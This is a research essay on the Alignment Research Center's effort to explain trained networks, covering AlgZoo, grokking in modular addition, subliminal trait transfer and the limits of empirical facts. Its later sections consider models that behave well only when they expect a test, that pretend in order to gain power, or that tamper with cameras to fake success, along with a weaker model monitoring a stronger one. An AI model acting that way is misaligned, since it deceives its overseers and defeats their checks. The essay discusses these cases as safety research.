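ARC approximates $f$ by a polynomial in the inputs and collects the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. With ten inputs, the degree-1 table has ten entries and the degree-2 table has 100. The average, variance and higher cumulants of $f$ are infinite sums of products of these entries. An estimator therefore needs the tables and a way to approximate the sums.

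ARC addresses the first problem by supplying the tables as advice. The tables fit within the permitted length as long as the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to match. ARC believes an explainer can learn the tables in parallel with SGD.

The algebra suggests how this could work. Suppose SGD processes an example $x$ on which the output is too high by $e$. Leaving aside the final activation function, each $v_j$ changes in proportion to $-e\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, so the table for degree 1 changes in proportion to

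$$-e\sum_j \sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,w_j$$

Because the $w_j$ are random and numerous, their components in directions other than $x$ nearly cancel, leaving the sum close to a multiple of $x$. Each training step therefore adds a multiple of the training example to the table. For higher degrees, a step adds products of the example's entries, along with some simpler terms. An explainer could build the tables from the examples and errors in the training record, without examining the million or so hidden neurons one by one.

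This is the clearest case so far of a training history becoming an explanation that an estimator can use. But the history may not be necessary, because the tables depend only on the final weights and can feasibly be computed from them. With ten inputs and a million hidden neurons, the table for degree 3 takes about as much computation as 100 runs of the network, and the table for degree 6 about as much as 100,000 runs. A training run with several hundred thousand steps takes more computation than that, so an explainer allowed as much computation as training could ignore the history and compute both tables at the end. The history saves computation here, but it doesn't provide anything that would be infeasible to compute from the weights, in the way that the factors of a large number are infeasible to compute from the number.

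The second problem, approximating the infinite sums, was still open when ARC described the work. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator can approximate them by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs a fast way to calculate the terms and to recognize those that are too small to matter. ARC reported substantial partial progress, but noted that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained MLPs as a key challenge, and thought that handling them would probably require access to the training history.

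### Finding the largest of several numbers

A transformer is the kind of network used in modern language models. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small one to output the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on its accuracy in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. ARC supported the work and described its results in 2024.

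A proof that checks every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but it is very long. If the network receives four numbers and each has 64 possible values, the proof must check about 16.8 million inputs. A one-line proof can show only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues used what they had learned about how the network works to construct several proofs between these extremes. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length. The number of steps in one of these, the "cubic" proof, grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and $64^3$ is only 262,144. But the bounds also got looser as the proofs got shorter.

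These proofs, like any proof about a network, have to allow for the worst case, so their bounds are loose. For example, if 100 small effects can each change an output by up to 0.01 in either direction, a proof must allow for a total change of 1. But if the effects are independent, the total will typically be no more than about 0.1.

Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic account of the same transformer that uses the second kind of calculation. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven bounds. This supports ARC's view that proof is too strict a standard, at least for a network this small. Like other heuristic estimates, these are open to revision, and they would be wrong if the small effects happened to reinforce one another.

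People worked out both accounts from the final weights. The accounts are good evidence that an explanation of this network exists, but they don't show that an algorithm can find such explanations with about as much compute as training takes.

### AlgZoo

AlgZoo, which ARC released in 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent by far the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. These are recurrent networks, which read one number $x_t$ at a time and update a list of hidden values $h_t$:

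$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right)$$

A last set of weights turns the final hidden values into a score for each position. ARC studied three of these networks in detail and built better ones by hand.

| Weights | Hidden values | Sequence length | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built network | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much cheaper than sampling |
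| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | None that matches sampling |

The smallest hand-built network is simple enough to follow completely. After the first number, its two hidden values are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. The next step combines these with $x_1$ to give $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The score for the first position is the first minus the second, which equals $x_1-x_0$, and the score for the second position is $x_0-x_1$. If $x_1$ is larger, the first position gets the higher score, which is correct because $x_0$ is then the second-largest number.

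The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but its values are less neat. The difference between its two scores is $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and vary between regions of the plane. In four of the regions, the relative size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal to guarantee it, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get that close.

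In surprise accounting, the explanation takes around 40 bits. Checking the signs of the weights and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14, comparing the coefficients in the four regions adds 4, and the near-equality in the other two adds about 22. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, so it considers the network fully understood.

But this analysis checks nearly every region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too, although it is less sure.

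Checking regions is no longer feasible for a network with 432 weights, so ARC looked for hidden values with a recognizable meaning. It found two that together track the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. One holds the maximum up to the previous step, and the other holds how much the latest number raised it. Other hidden values hold approximately the maximum with one position left out, minus the latest number. Such a maximum is useful because leaving out a position lowers it only if that position held the largest number. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network with 22 hidden values that is right 99% of the time.

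Although the trained network has only 16 hidden values, ARC could identify the roles of just five. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't fit the pattern. ARC also didn't account for the errors in its approximations, which grow as the hidden values get more complicated. The hand-built network shows one way to solve the task, but it doesn't predict that the trained network will be right 95.3% of the time. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling in estimating this accuracy.

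This is a serious limitation because the task takes one sentence to state, the distribution of inputs is known exactly, and the whole network would fit on a page. A large language model has none of these advantages. However, ARC doesn't expect explanations of large networks to come from people interpreting hidden values one at a time, so the failure is stronger evidence against this style of analysis than against ARC's claim that efficient explanations exist.

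### Why recurrent networks are harder

A recurrent network that reads ten numbers resembles a ten-layer network in which every layer has the same weights. Sharing weights undermines the methods that work for random MLPs, where each layer's weights are independent of everything computed before it. In a recurrent network, the hidden values at step 5 depend on the same weights that will act on them at step 6, so an estimator can't treat the two as independent.

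Suppose each layer has one neuron and no activation function, and multiplies its input by a random weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the input is 1 and ten layers have independent weights, the average squared output is 1. If all ten layers share one weight $w$, it is the average of $w^{20}$, which is 654,729,075. Wider layers reduce this effect, but ARC still expects interesting structure to be far more likely in random recurrent networks than in random MLPs.

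The 432-weight network is also very narrow for its depth. The conjectured error for random MLPs is proportional to $(L/n)^K$, and with ten steps and 16 hidden values, $L/n$ is about 0.6. Tracking more cumulants would therefore barely help even if the weights were random and independent, which they are not.

### Testing whether the history helps

Except for the work on two-layer networks, these results use only the weights. The train-and-explain statement lets the explainer replay the training, so neither ARC's failure to explain the 432-weight network nor the successes on smaller networks directly test it.

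AlgZoo would suit such a test because its networks are small enough that anyone can train thousands of them and save every update. One explainer would receive only the final weights, and another would receive the full training history. Both would have the same compute budget, a small multiple of the compute used for training, and would write advice for the same estimator. If the second explainer's advice led to estimates as accurate as sampling and the first explainer's did not, that would be evidence that the history helps. A useful control would give the second explainer the history from a different seed. If the estimates were just as good, the explainer would only be using general facts about how such networks learn.

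This comparison would need many networks, since an estimate for a single network can be close by chance. ARC suggests adding noise to the weights of one trained network and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. That works for methods that examine only the weights. It is less suitable for testing training history as an explanation, because the added noise was never part of the training run. ARC's other suggestion, averaging over networks trained from different seeds, would avoid this problem but takes more compute.

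The result would also have to hold as the networks grow. In the two-layer case, an explainer can compute the tables from the weights with a moderate amount of computation, so a small advantage from using the history might be only a constant factor. The history would matter much more if the computation needed to work from the weights alone grew faster than the computation needed for training. The main obstacle is that nobody has yet shown how to build the second explainer for these networks.

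### ARC's odds

Christiano puts the odds of finding explanations efficiently below 50%, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to use them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The 10% therefore depends on much more than whether efficient explanations exist, since ARC could be right that they do and still run out of time.

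Christiano also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually quick for such a theoretical research program. But it is unclear what would count as finding out. In the comments on his post, a commenter replying on ARC's behalf concedes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and says that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC already expects the 432-weight network to be very difficult, so another year without an explanation of it should lower confidence in the program only moderately. Confidence should fall further if ARC builds an explainer that uses the full training history and its estimates are still worse than sampling on networks of this size.

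## Modular addition and inherited preferences: what recorded training runs show

Nobody has built an explainer for AlgZoo that uses the training history, but researchers have compared histories with mechanisms in a small transformer that learns modular addition and in a language model that picks up a preference from lists of numbers. In both experiments, we can check which parts of the history helped to explain the result, though neither tested ARC's claim.

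### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the other pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

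By studying the final weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on a circle. It represents a number $a$ by the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. It then adds the angles of the two numbers, $x$ and $y$, with the standard identities, such as

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

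Each candidate answer $c$ gets a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is correct.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the numbers 5 and 4 have angles of about 257° and 206°. These add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle of 2. But 1 and 3 lie close to 2 on the circle and also score fairly well. Adding the scores from a different frequency separates 2 from 1 and 3.

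| Candidate answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The trained network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any one of them from its scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except these five reduced the loss by 70%.

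A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. It is incomplete as an explanation in ARC's sense, because it explains the network's success better than its remaining loss. On unseen pairs, the sum's loss is $4.7\times10^{-8}$ and the network's is $2.4\times10^{-7}$, so an estimator that relied on the sum would underestimate the network's loss by a factor of five.

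Nanda and colleagues also left open how the network's MLP layer computes the products in the identities. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain this by treating the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate an integral. It criticizes an earlier analysis for describing such a layer by running it on every input, because a list of all the outputs is no shorter than the thing it describes. Compact proofs of a network's accuracy are likewise meant to replace a check of every case.

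### What the checkpoints added

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Nanda and colleagues used checkpoints to follow the five frequencies through the run. They measured the loss with only these frequencies left in the scores, and the loss on the training pairs with these frequencies removed. The run divides into three phases:

- **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
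- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The network depends more and more on the five frequencies, even for pairs it has already memorized. Its loss on unseen pairs barely changes.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay, a part of the training algorithm that constantly shrinks the weights, removes the memorized solution. The loss on unseen pairs suddenly falls.

The checkpoints showed that the circuit had been growing for 8,000 epochs before accuracy jumped, which the final weights don't show. They also suggested a cause, since the circular solution needs smaller weights than memorization does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularization, the networks didn't grok.

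But the researchers could interpret the checkpoints only because they already knew which frequencies to look for. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he had worked hard to understand the final network, and then what happened in training "just fell out". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically obtain such measures by understanding the final network first. ARC needs an explainer that works in the other direction and finds the mechanism by following the training run. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump in accuracy would occur.

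The history was more useful for predicting other training runs. The survey describes an account of grokking in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one. The two circuits differ in how efficiently they use the weights. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalize goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on a much smaller dataset.

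*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain the learned mechanism from the start of training. In a two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on how large each frequency is in the neuron's starting weights and how misaligned its phases are. This is close to what ARC wants from an explainer, because anyone with the seed could generate the starting weights, calculate these quantities, and predict each neuron's frequency before training finishes.

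Someone doing this would still have to know to look for frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training may not find a solution even if the network can represent it. It therefore works out which terms the statistics of the training data contribute to the early gradients, and derives the dominant frequencies from those terms. It says the approach extends to other tasks, such as XOR, and can predict some structures before training. This is the most promising evidence so far that a history can lead to a mechanism, but it comes from two-layer networks and tasks that people already understand well.

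### Several algorithms for the same task

Modular addition directly tests how much a teleological explanation, such as "the network was trained to add", can explain. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the method described above, the Clock, and others used a different one, the Pizza.

A Pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 both have their midpoints on the line from 4 to 10. The network works out the sum from the direction of this line. The method has a weakness: the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact center, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Modulo 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite each other,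 but the midpoints of nearly opposite pairs are still hard to tell apart. A Pizza network's score for the correct answer therefore contains an extra factor,

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|$$

which is close to zero for such pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With several circles, a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not opposite on the others, so the full network gets everything right.

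The architecture strongly influences which method a network learns. The Clock requires multiplying values, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. When the researchers increased how much of this mechanism a network could use, the method changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. The transition point depended on the network's width, and initialization could change the outcome. Many networks seemed to use neither method. Of the transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34% of those with one layer met the researchers' criterion for storing numbers on circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did.

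So two networks can do the same task perfectly using different mechanisms. An estimator that only has to predict accuracy could ignore the difference, since accuracy is 100% for both. But predicting how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others would require taking the mechanism into account, because in a Pizza network that margin varies with the distance between the two inputs.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods are variants of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In the approximate version, each group of neurons narrows down the possible answers, and the groups together leave only one. If they are right, we can predict the mechanism from the task at an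 abstract level. But the abstract description covers both Clock and Pizza networks, so we still have to examine the particular network to learn which pairs get low scores.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues, including ARC's Jacob Hilton, reported an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" language model has some trait, such as a preference for owls, and generates text unrelated to it. A "student" model trained on this text acquires the trait.

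Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt (standing instructions) that tells it to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues random sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, until they have 10,000 usable examples.
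3. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instructions, and trains on these examples.
4. The student answers 50 questions on topics such as its favorite animal, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and in up to 50.4% afterward.

Training on numbers alone does not have this effect. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained control students on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions. They compared the direction in which each student's activations (the intermediate values in its computation) had shifted with the direction in which the trait instructions shift the teacher's. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the controls stayed around 0.1, while the other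 students moved steadily toward the teacher's direction.

The numbers must therefore carry some signal that a reader could not recognize. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the effect mostly disappears when researchers exclude from training the few positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different digits. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers also destroys the effect. The same data usually have no such effect on a student based on a different model, so the data explain the trait only in combination with the student's starting weights.

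### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues gave a theorem for the case where teacher and student start from identical weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step and changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let $J$ be the table of how strongly each of those outputs responds to each weight. To a first approximation, the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by $J\Delta_T$, and its step is

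$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two steps is

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, whatever the inputs. Since the teacher's step lowered the loss on the teacher's own task, the student's step lowers that loss too, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation.

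A model with two weights illustrates this. Its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). Training the teacher to raise its output on the input (1, 2) moves its weights to (0.1, 0.2) and its output there to 0.5. The student is trained only on the input (1, −1), to match the teacher's output of −0.1. Gradient descent moves the student's weights to (−0.05, 0.05), which also raises its output on (1, 2) from 0 to 0.05, although it was never trained on that input.

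Another student starts at (−0.4, 0). Its output on (1, −1) is −0.4, so it has to increase that output to match the teacher. Its weights move to (−0.25, −0.15), which lowers its output on (1, 2) from −0.4 to −0.55. The gap it closed came mostly from its different starting point, not from what the teacher had learned.

The theorem covers less than the experiments. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, it holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned. It also concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't cover one that differs only by a system prompt.

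*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the alignment lasts. Its small network had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on digits using only the ten outputs. The student started with the same weights as the teacher had and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Although the student never trained on digits, it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 seeds, while guessing would get 10%.

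The student's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the three extra outputs just as well as before. This is strong evidence that the overlap caused the improvement in digit recognition, because the intervention changed almost nothing else. The small overlap is consistent with *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which derives that overlap is weak when the student imitates few outputs relative to the width of the last hidden layer. Here the student imitated 3 outputs, and the layer had 256 neurons.

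### From the instructions to the weights

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of how a student inherits a preference from a teacher that has only been given instructions. They found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts roughly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. A student that imitates the teacher's outputs learns to add a similar vector itself, which helps it predict the numbers the teacher writes and also makes it talk about cats.

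They tested this by intervening on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but left the instructions in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers showed almost none of the trait. When they added the vector without any instructions, the trait passed to the students. Undoing the trained student's shift along its learned vector removed more than half of the trait.

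This explanation also predicts new cases. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how often adding the vector to the original model made it name the animal, and then trained students. This rate was strongly correlated with how often the students named the animal. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, the vector never made the model name the animal, and no student acquired the preference. Peacocks seemed to be an exception because their vector worked well but the preference didn't transfer in two epochs, though it did after ten. Someone could therefore predict many of the outcomes from the original model and the instructions before training any students.

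The vector also helps explain why the starting weights matter, since a direction that means "cats" in one model means something else in another. Vectors from the model OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number sequences. The vectors did improve predictions between two versions of OLMo, which presumably have similar weights.

The researchers needed only a small part of the training history for this, because they could compare the student with the model it started from instead of following each update. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies acquired traits from the change in the weights, without even having access to the training data. This suggests that keeping the starting weights may help an explainer more than keeping the data, at least for this type of behavior.

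### How far the effect extends

Nief et al. and Blank et al. found the effect in language models only with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how complex it can be. In the wolf experiment, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief et al. trained all the weights. Kitkana and Arora's digit networks showed the effect without LoRA, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation, although Nief et al. call the effect a LoRA artifact.

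The prompt matters too. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers was tested with the same system prompt it had during training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate at the same rank was 95.7%. They found no effect with Llama 3.1.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also matters. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD fails to install the vector because a few weights with very large gradients dominate the updates. The optimizer Adam avoids this by scaling each weight's updates separately.

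Other work complicates the rule that the two models must share their starting weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies preferences for 30 colors and finds that a student sometimes acquires a related preference more strongly than the teacher's own. Shared starting weights are an important part of the explanation, but they don't by themselves determine whether a trait transfers or which trait the student acquires.

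### By-products of training

The digit experiment raises an objection to explaining a network by its training. Removing the student's ability to recognize digits left the loss it was trained on unchanged, so training produced that ability without selecting for it. Other features of a network may be left over from an earlier stage of training or be chance effects of the random seed.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, considers this a reason to study the whole of training. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", adapting a famous remark about biology and evolution. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient), she argues that someone who looks only at a finished model can easily mistake a pleasing story for a useful analysis.

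In trained image classifiers, for example, the remaining class-selective neurons are mostly left over from an earlier stage of training when they were useful. These neurons respond mainly to one class, such as a certain kind of animal, so it can look as if the network uses them to recognize that class. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) followed them through training. In the early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs and soon subsided. Switching off the selective neurons did much more damage during that early period than later.

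This supports Saphra, but less strongly than it might seem. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had already found that selective neurons harm performance, and that the training history then explained why the network had them. An estimator that only has to predict outputs would not need that explanation, because the final weights fully determine what the neurons do. The history would help it mainly by indicating which parts of the network it could safely ignore.

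Networks trained on modular addition also contain parts they barely use. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied represents its inputs at six frequencies but makes significant use of only five. Zhong and colleagues found that each of the three main circles in a Pizza network had a companion circle that works best for the pairs on which the main circle fails. Yet the main circles alone give 99.7% accuracy, while the companions alone give only 16.7%. The researchers conjecture that the companions formed early to compensate for the main circles and that weight decay later made the companions mostly irrelevant. They didn't test this, but it could be tested by removing the companions at different checkpoints. If the conjecture is right, removing them should hurt performance more early in training than at the end.

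The random seed can affect behavior more seriously. In *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra reports that when her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, the results fell into distinct clusters. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, connect such clusters to different ways of generalizing. They point out that averaging over seeds means deciding in advance to treat these differences as noise. ARC's train-and-explain statement also averages its error over seeds, but its explainer receives the particular seed, so in principle it can account for that seed's effects.

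The claim that training explains every feature of a network can be read in two ways. The digit experiment refutes the stronger reading, that training selected every feature because the feature lowered the loss. The weaker reading, that every feature merely resulted from the training run, allows for by-products, but no observation could count against it because it is true of every trained network.

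A version of the claim that survives and is still testable has to name a particular cause in the run and predict what happens without it. Several explanations in this section meet that standard. If the digit student had still recognized digits after Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from its updates, their explanation would have been wrong. The account of the cleanup phase would also have been wrong if networks had grokked just as well without weight decay or any other regularization. Biderman and colleagues ask for predictions made before a run finishes, and ideally before it begins. The steering vectors come close, since they indicate in advance which animals a student will come to prefer.

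By-products also make ARC's task harder. ARC wants to explain the coincidence of a network's low loss. A student's preference for wolves isn't part of that coincidence, because the student's training loss concerns only numbers. But an estimator that has to predict how often the student mentions wolves must account for the preference. An explainer that recorded only what lowered the loss would miss the digit student's ability entirely, so an explainer would have to track everything the updates changed.

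## “Obama” after “Barack”: facts a model takes from its data

A network that adds modulo 7 outputs 2 for 5 + 4, and that answer is correct for a mathematical reason. Much of what a language model learns has no such reason. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name won the US presidency in 2008 and people wrote about him. The network does not contain that history, so no analysis of its weights would recover it.

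One can in principle trace how the weights turn "Barack" into "Obama", which explains why the network outputs "Obama" but not why that prediction is correct. ARC wants to explain the network's low loss, and the loss depends on which words actually come next. The explanation therefore has to include an empirical regularity, a fact taken from the data that cannot be derived from the network's computation.

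Surprise accounting shows why some facts have no deeper explanation. Suppose someone assigns each of 1,024 first names a surname drawn at random from 1,024 surnames, and a network correctly completes a million names. Without an explanation, each correct surname carries 10 bits of surprise, or 10 million bits in all. A table of the assignments takes only 10,240 bits and removes all the surprise. No much shorter explanation could do this, because the assignments are random.

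So the principle that everything has an explanation needs an exception for facts like these, and ARC has to limit what the exception covers.

### Where an explainer may stop

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, argued after leaving that ARC's project was most likely to fail on this problem. He had noticed that researchers often postponed their hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, on which they were making little progress.

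If an explainer may take "Obama follows Barack" as given, it might also take as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. Tests would support both facts equally well. But the second would make the explanation worthless for safety, since it would be true of both an honest model and one that behaves well only because it expects a test.

In 2025 ARC wanted a score for the quality of an explanation and an explainer that improved the score within a budget, set as a percentage of the training compute. It didn't plan to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. The explainer would deal first with whatever was important and easy to explain. For this to work, the explainer must gain nothing by trying to explain facts about names, but if a model behaves well in tests because it wants power and pretending helps, the explainer must easily find that reason. Matolcsi saw no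 plan for a score that would treat the two cases so differently.

He also worried that the explainer would use its compute on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. An explainer rewarded for better explanations might therefore try to derive Newton's theory, even though the model never learned it. This could take far more compute than the training did, and the explainer might run out before it explained why the model behaves well.

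Limiting the explainer to the model's reasoning would not solve this. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can separate that reasoning from facts about the outside world. Safety can also depend on what a model has learned about the world. For example, estimating how often a deployed model will encounter a signal to start a coup may require an explanation of the model's predictions about deployment. The model's reasoning also probably has quirks that the model can't explain, just as people can't explain some quirks of their own psychology, so the explainer could waste its budget there too.

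ARC usually answered that an explanation only needs to know as much as the model knows. Matolcsi doubted that this phrase has a clear meaning. It is hard to say what a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers "knows" about its own method.

ARC also considered giving the explainer a narrower target. Suppose a trusted, weaker model can reliably judge whether a stronger model's action would be catastrophic, but thinks for too long to check every action. The explainer could treat the two models as a single network and explain why its final output is almost never "catastrophic". It could then concentrate on the parts of the stronger model that affect this output. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no method for tracing the output back to those parts.

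A further difficulty is that language models spend much of their training on pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word of a huge body of text. An explainer that follows the training run has to start by explaining why these predictions are good, long before anyone knows which behaviors will matter. Its explanation must also be general enough to adapt when later training turns the model into, say, an assistant. Matolcsi finds this daunting but possible in theory, because the model's own abilities adapt in the same way.

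He also asks what would happen if a company stopped training from scratch and only modified a model it had pretrained years earlier. ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. If the company had kept the training history, an explainer could instead replay the original run, though this would mean repeating the pretraining.

### Tools, people and other agents

Some of a model's behavior depends on facts about the outside world that don't follow from its weights. If a model solves problems by running Python code, its success rate depends on whether the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web or talks to people, its success also depends on what the web contains and how people respond.

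Limiting an explanation to the information in the model creates another problem. Suppose a model treats a calculator as always correct, but the calculator gives a wrong answer 2% of the time. An explanation limited in this way would predict that every calculation succeeds, while the true rate is 98%. Matolcsi understood ARC to want an explanation of the real success rate, and could not see how this was compatible with the limit.

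Christiano, who replied in 2026 after returning to lead ARC, says the goal is to explain the model's real accuracy. The explanation should therefore include facts about the environment, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives the right result. An algorithm would learn these facts from data, much as a neural network does, by training to predict the intermediate quantities the explanation needs. In the example above, these would include the calculator's 2% error rate.

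People and other AI systems are harder to explain than calculators. Most of us explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent employees have the job of putting it there, without knowing where they buy it. Matolcsi expects any concise explanation of a world full of agents to need such teleological steps. But "a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond" predicts the same picture whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same is true if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work.

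Christiano largely accepts this limit for AI systems that build other AI systems. The first AI will be uncertain whether its successor is aligned, meaning that the successor does what people intend, and ARC offers no guarantee that an aligned AI will solve this problem. AIs doing research could use ARC's methods, as human researchers could. That is a reasonable place to stop, but an estimate of how often the first AI causes a catastrophe may then leave out the catastrophes that its successors cause.

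### Copying the choices that training makes

In the comments on Matolcsi's critique, a defender of ARC's plan pointed out that the same choice already arises in training. A network doesn't have enough weights to store every fact separately. Gradient descent stores "Obama follows Barack" as a bare fact but may compress "apples fall" and "pears fall" into something more general. It does this just by lowering the loss, without instructions about which facts to compress.

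The defender hopes that an explainer can make the same choices by minimizing a similar loss, taking a fact as given only to the extent that training did. A model that deceives people on purpose has a reason for each deceptive act, so "the model deceives" is not a basic fact from the model's point of view. An explainer that runs parallel to training would then not treat it as basic either.

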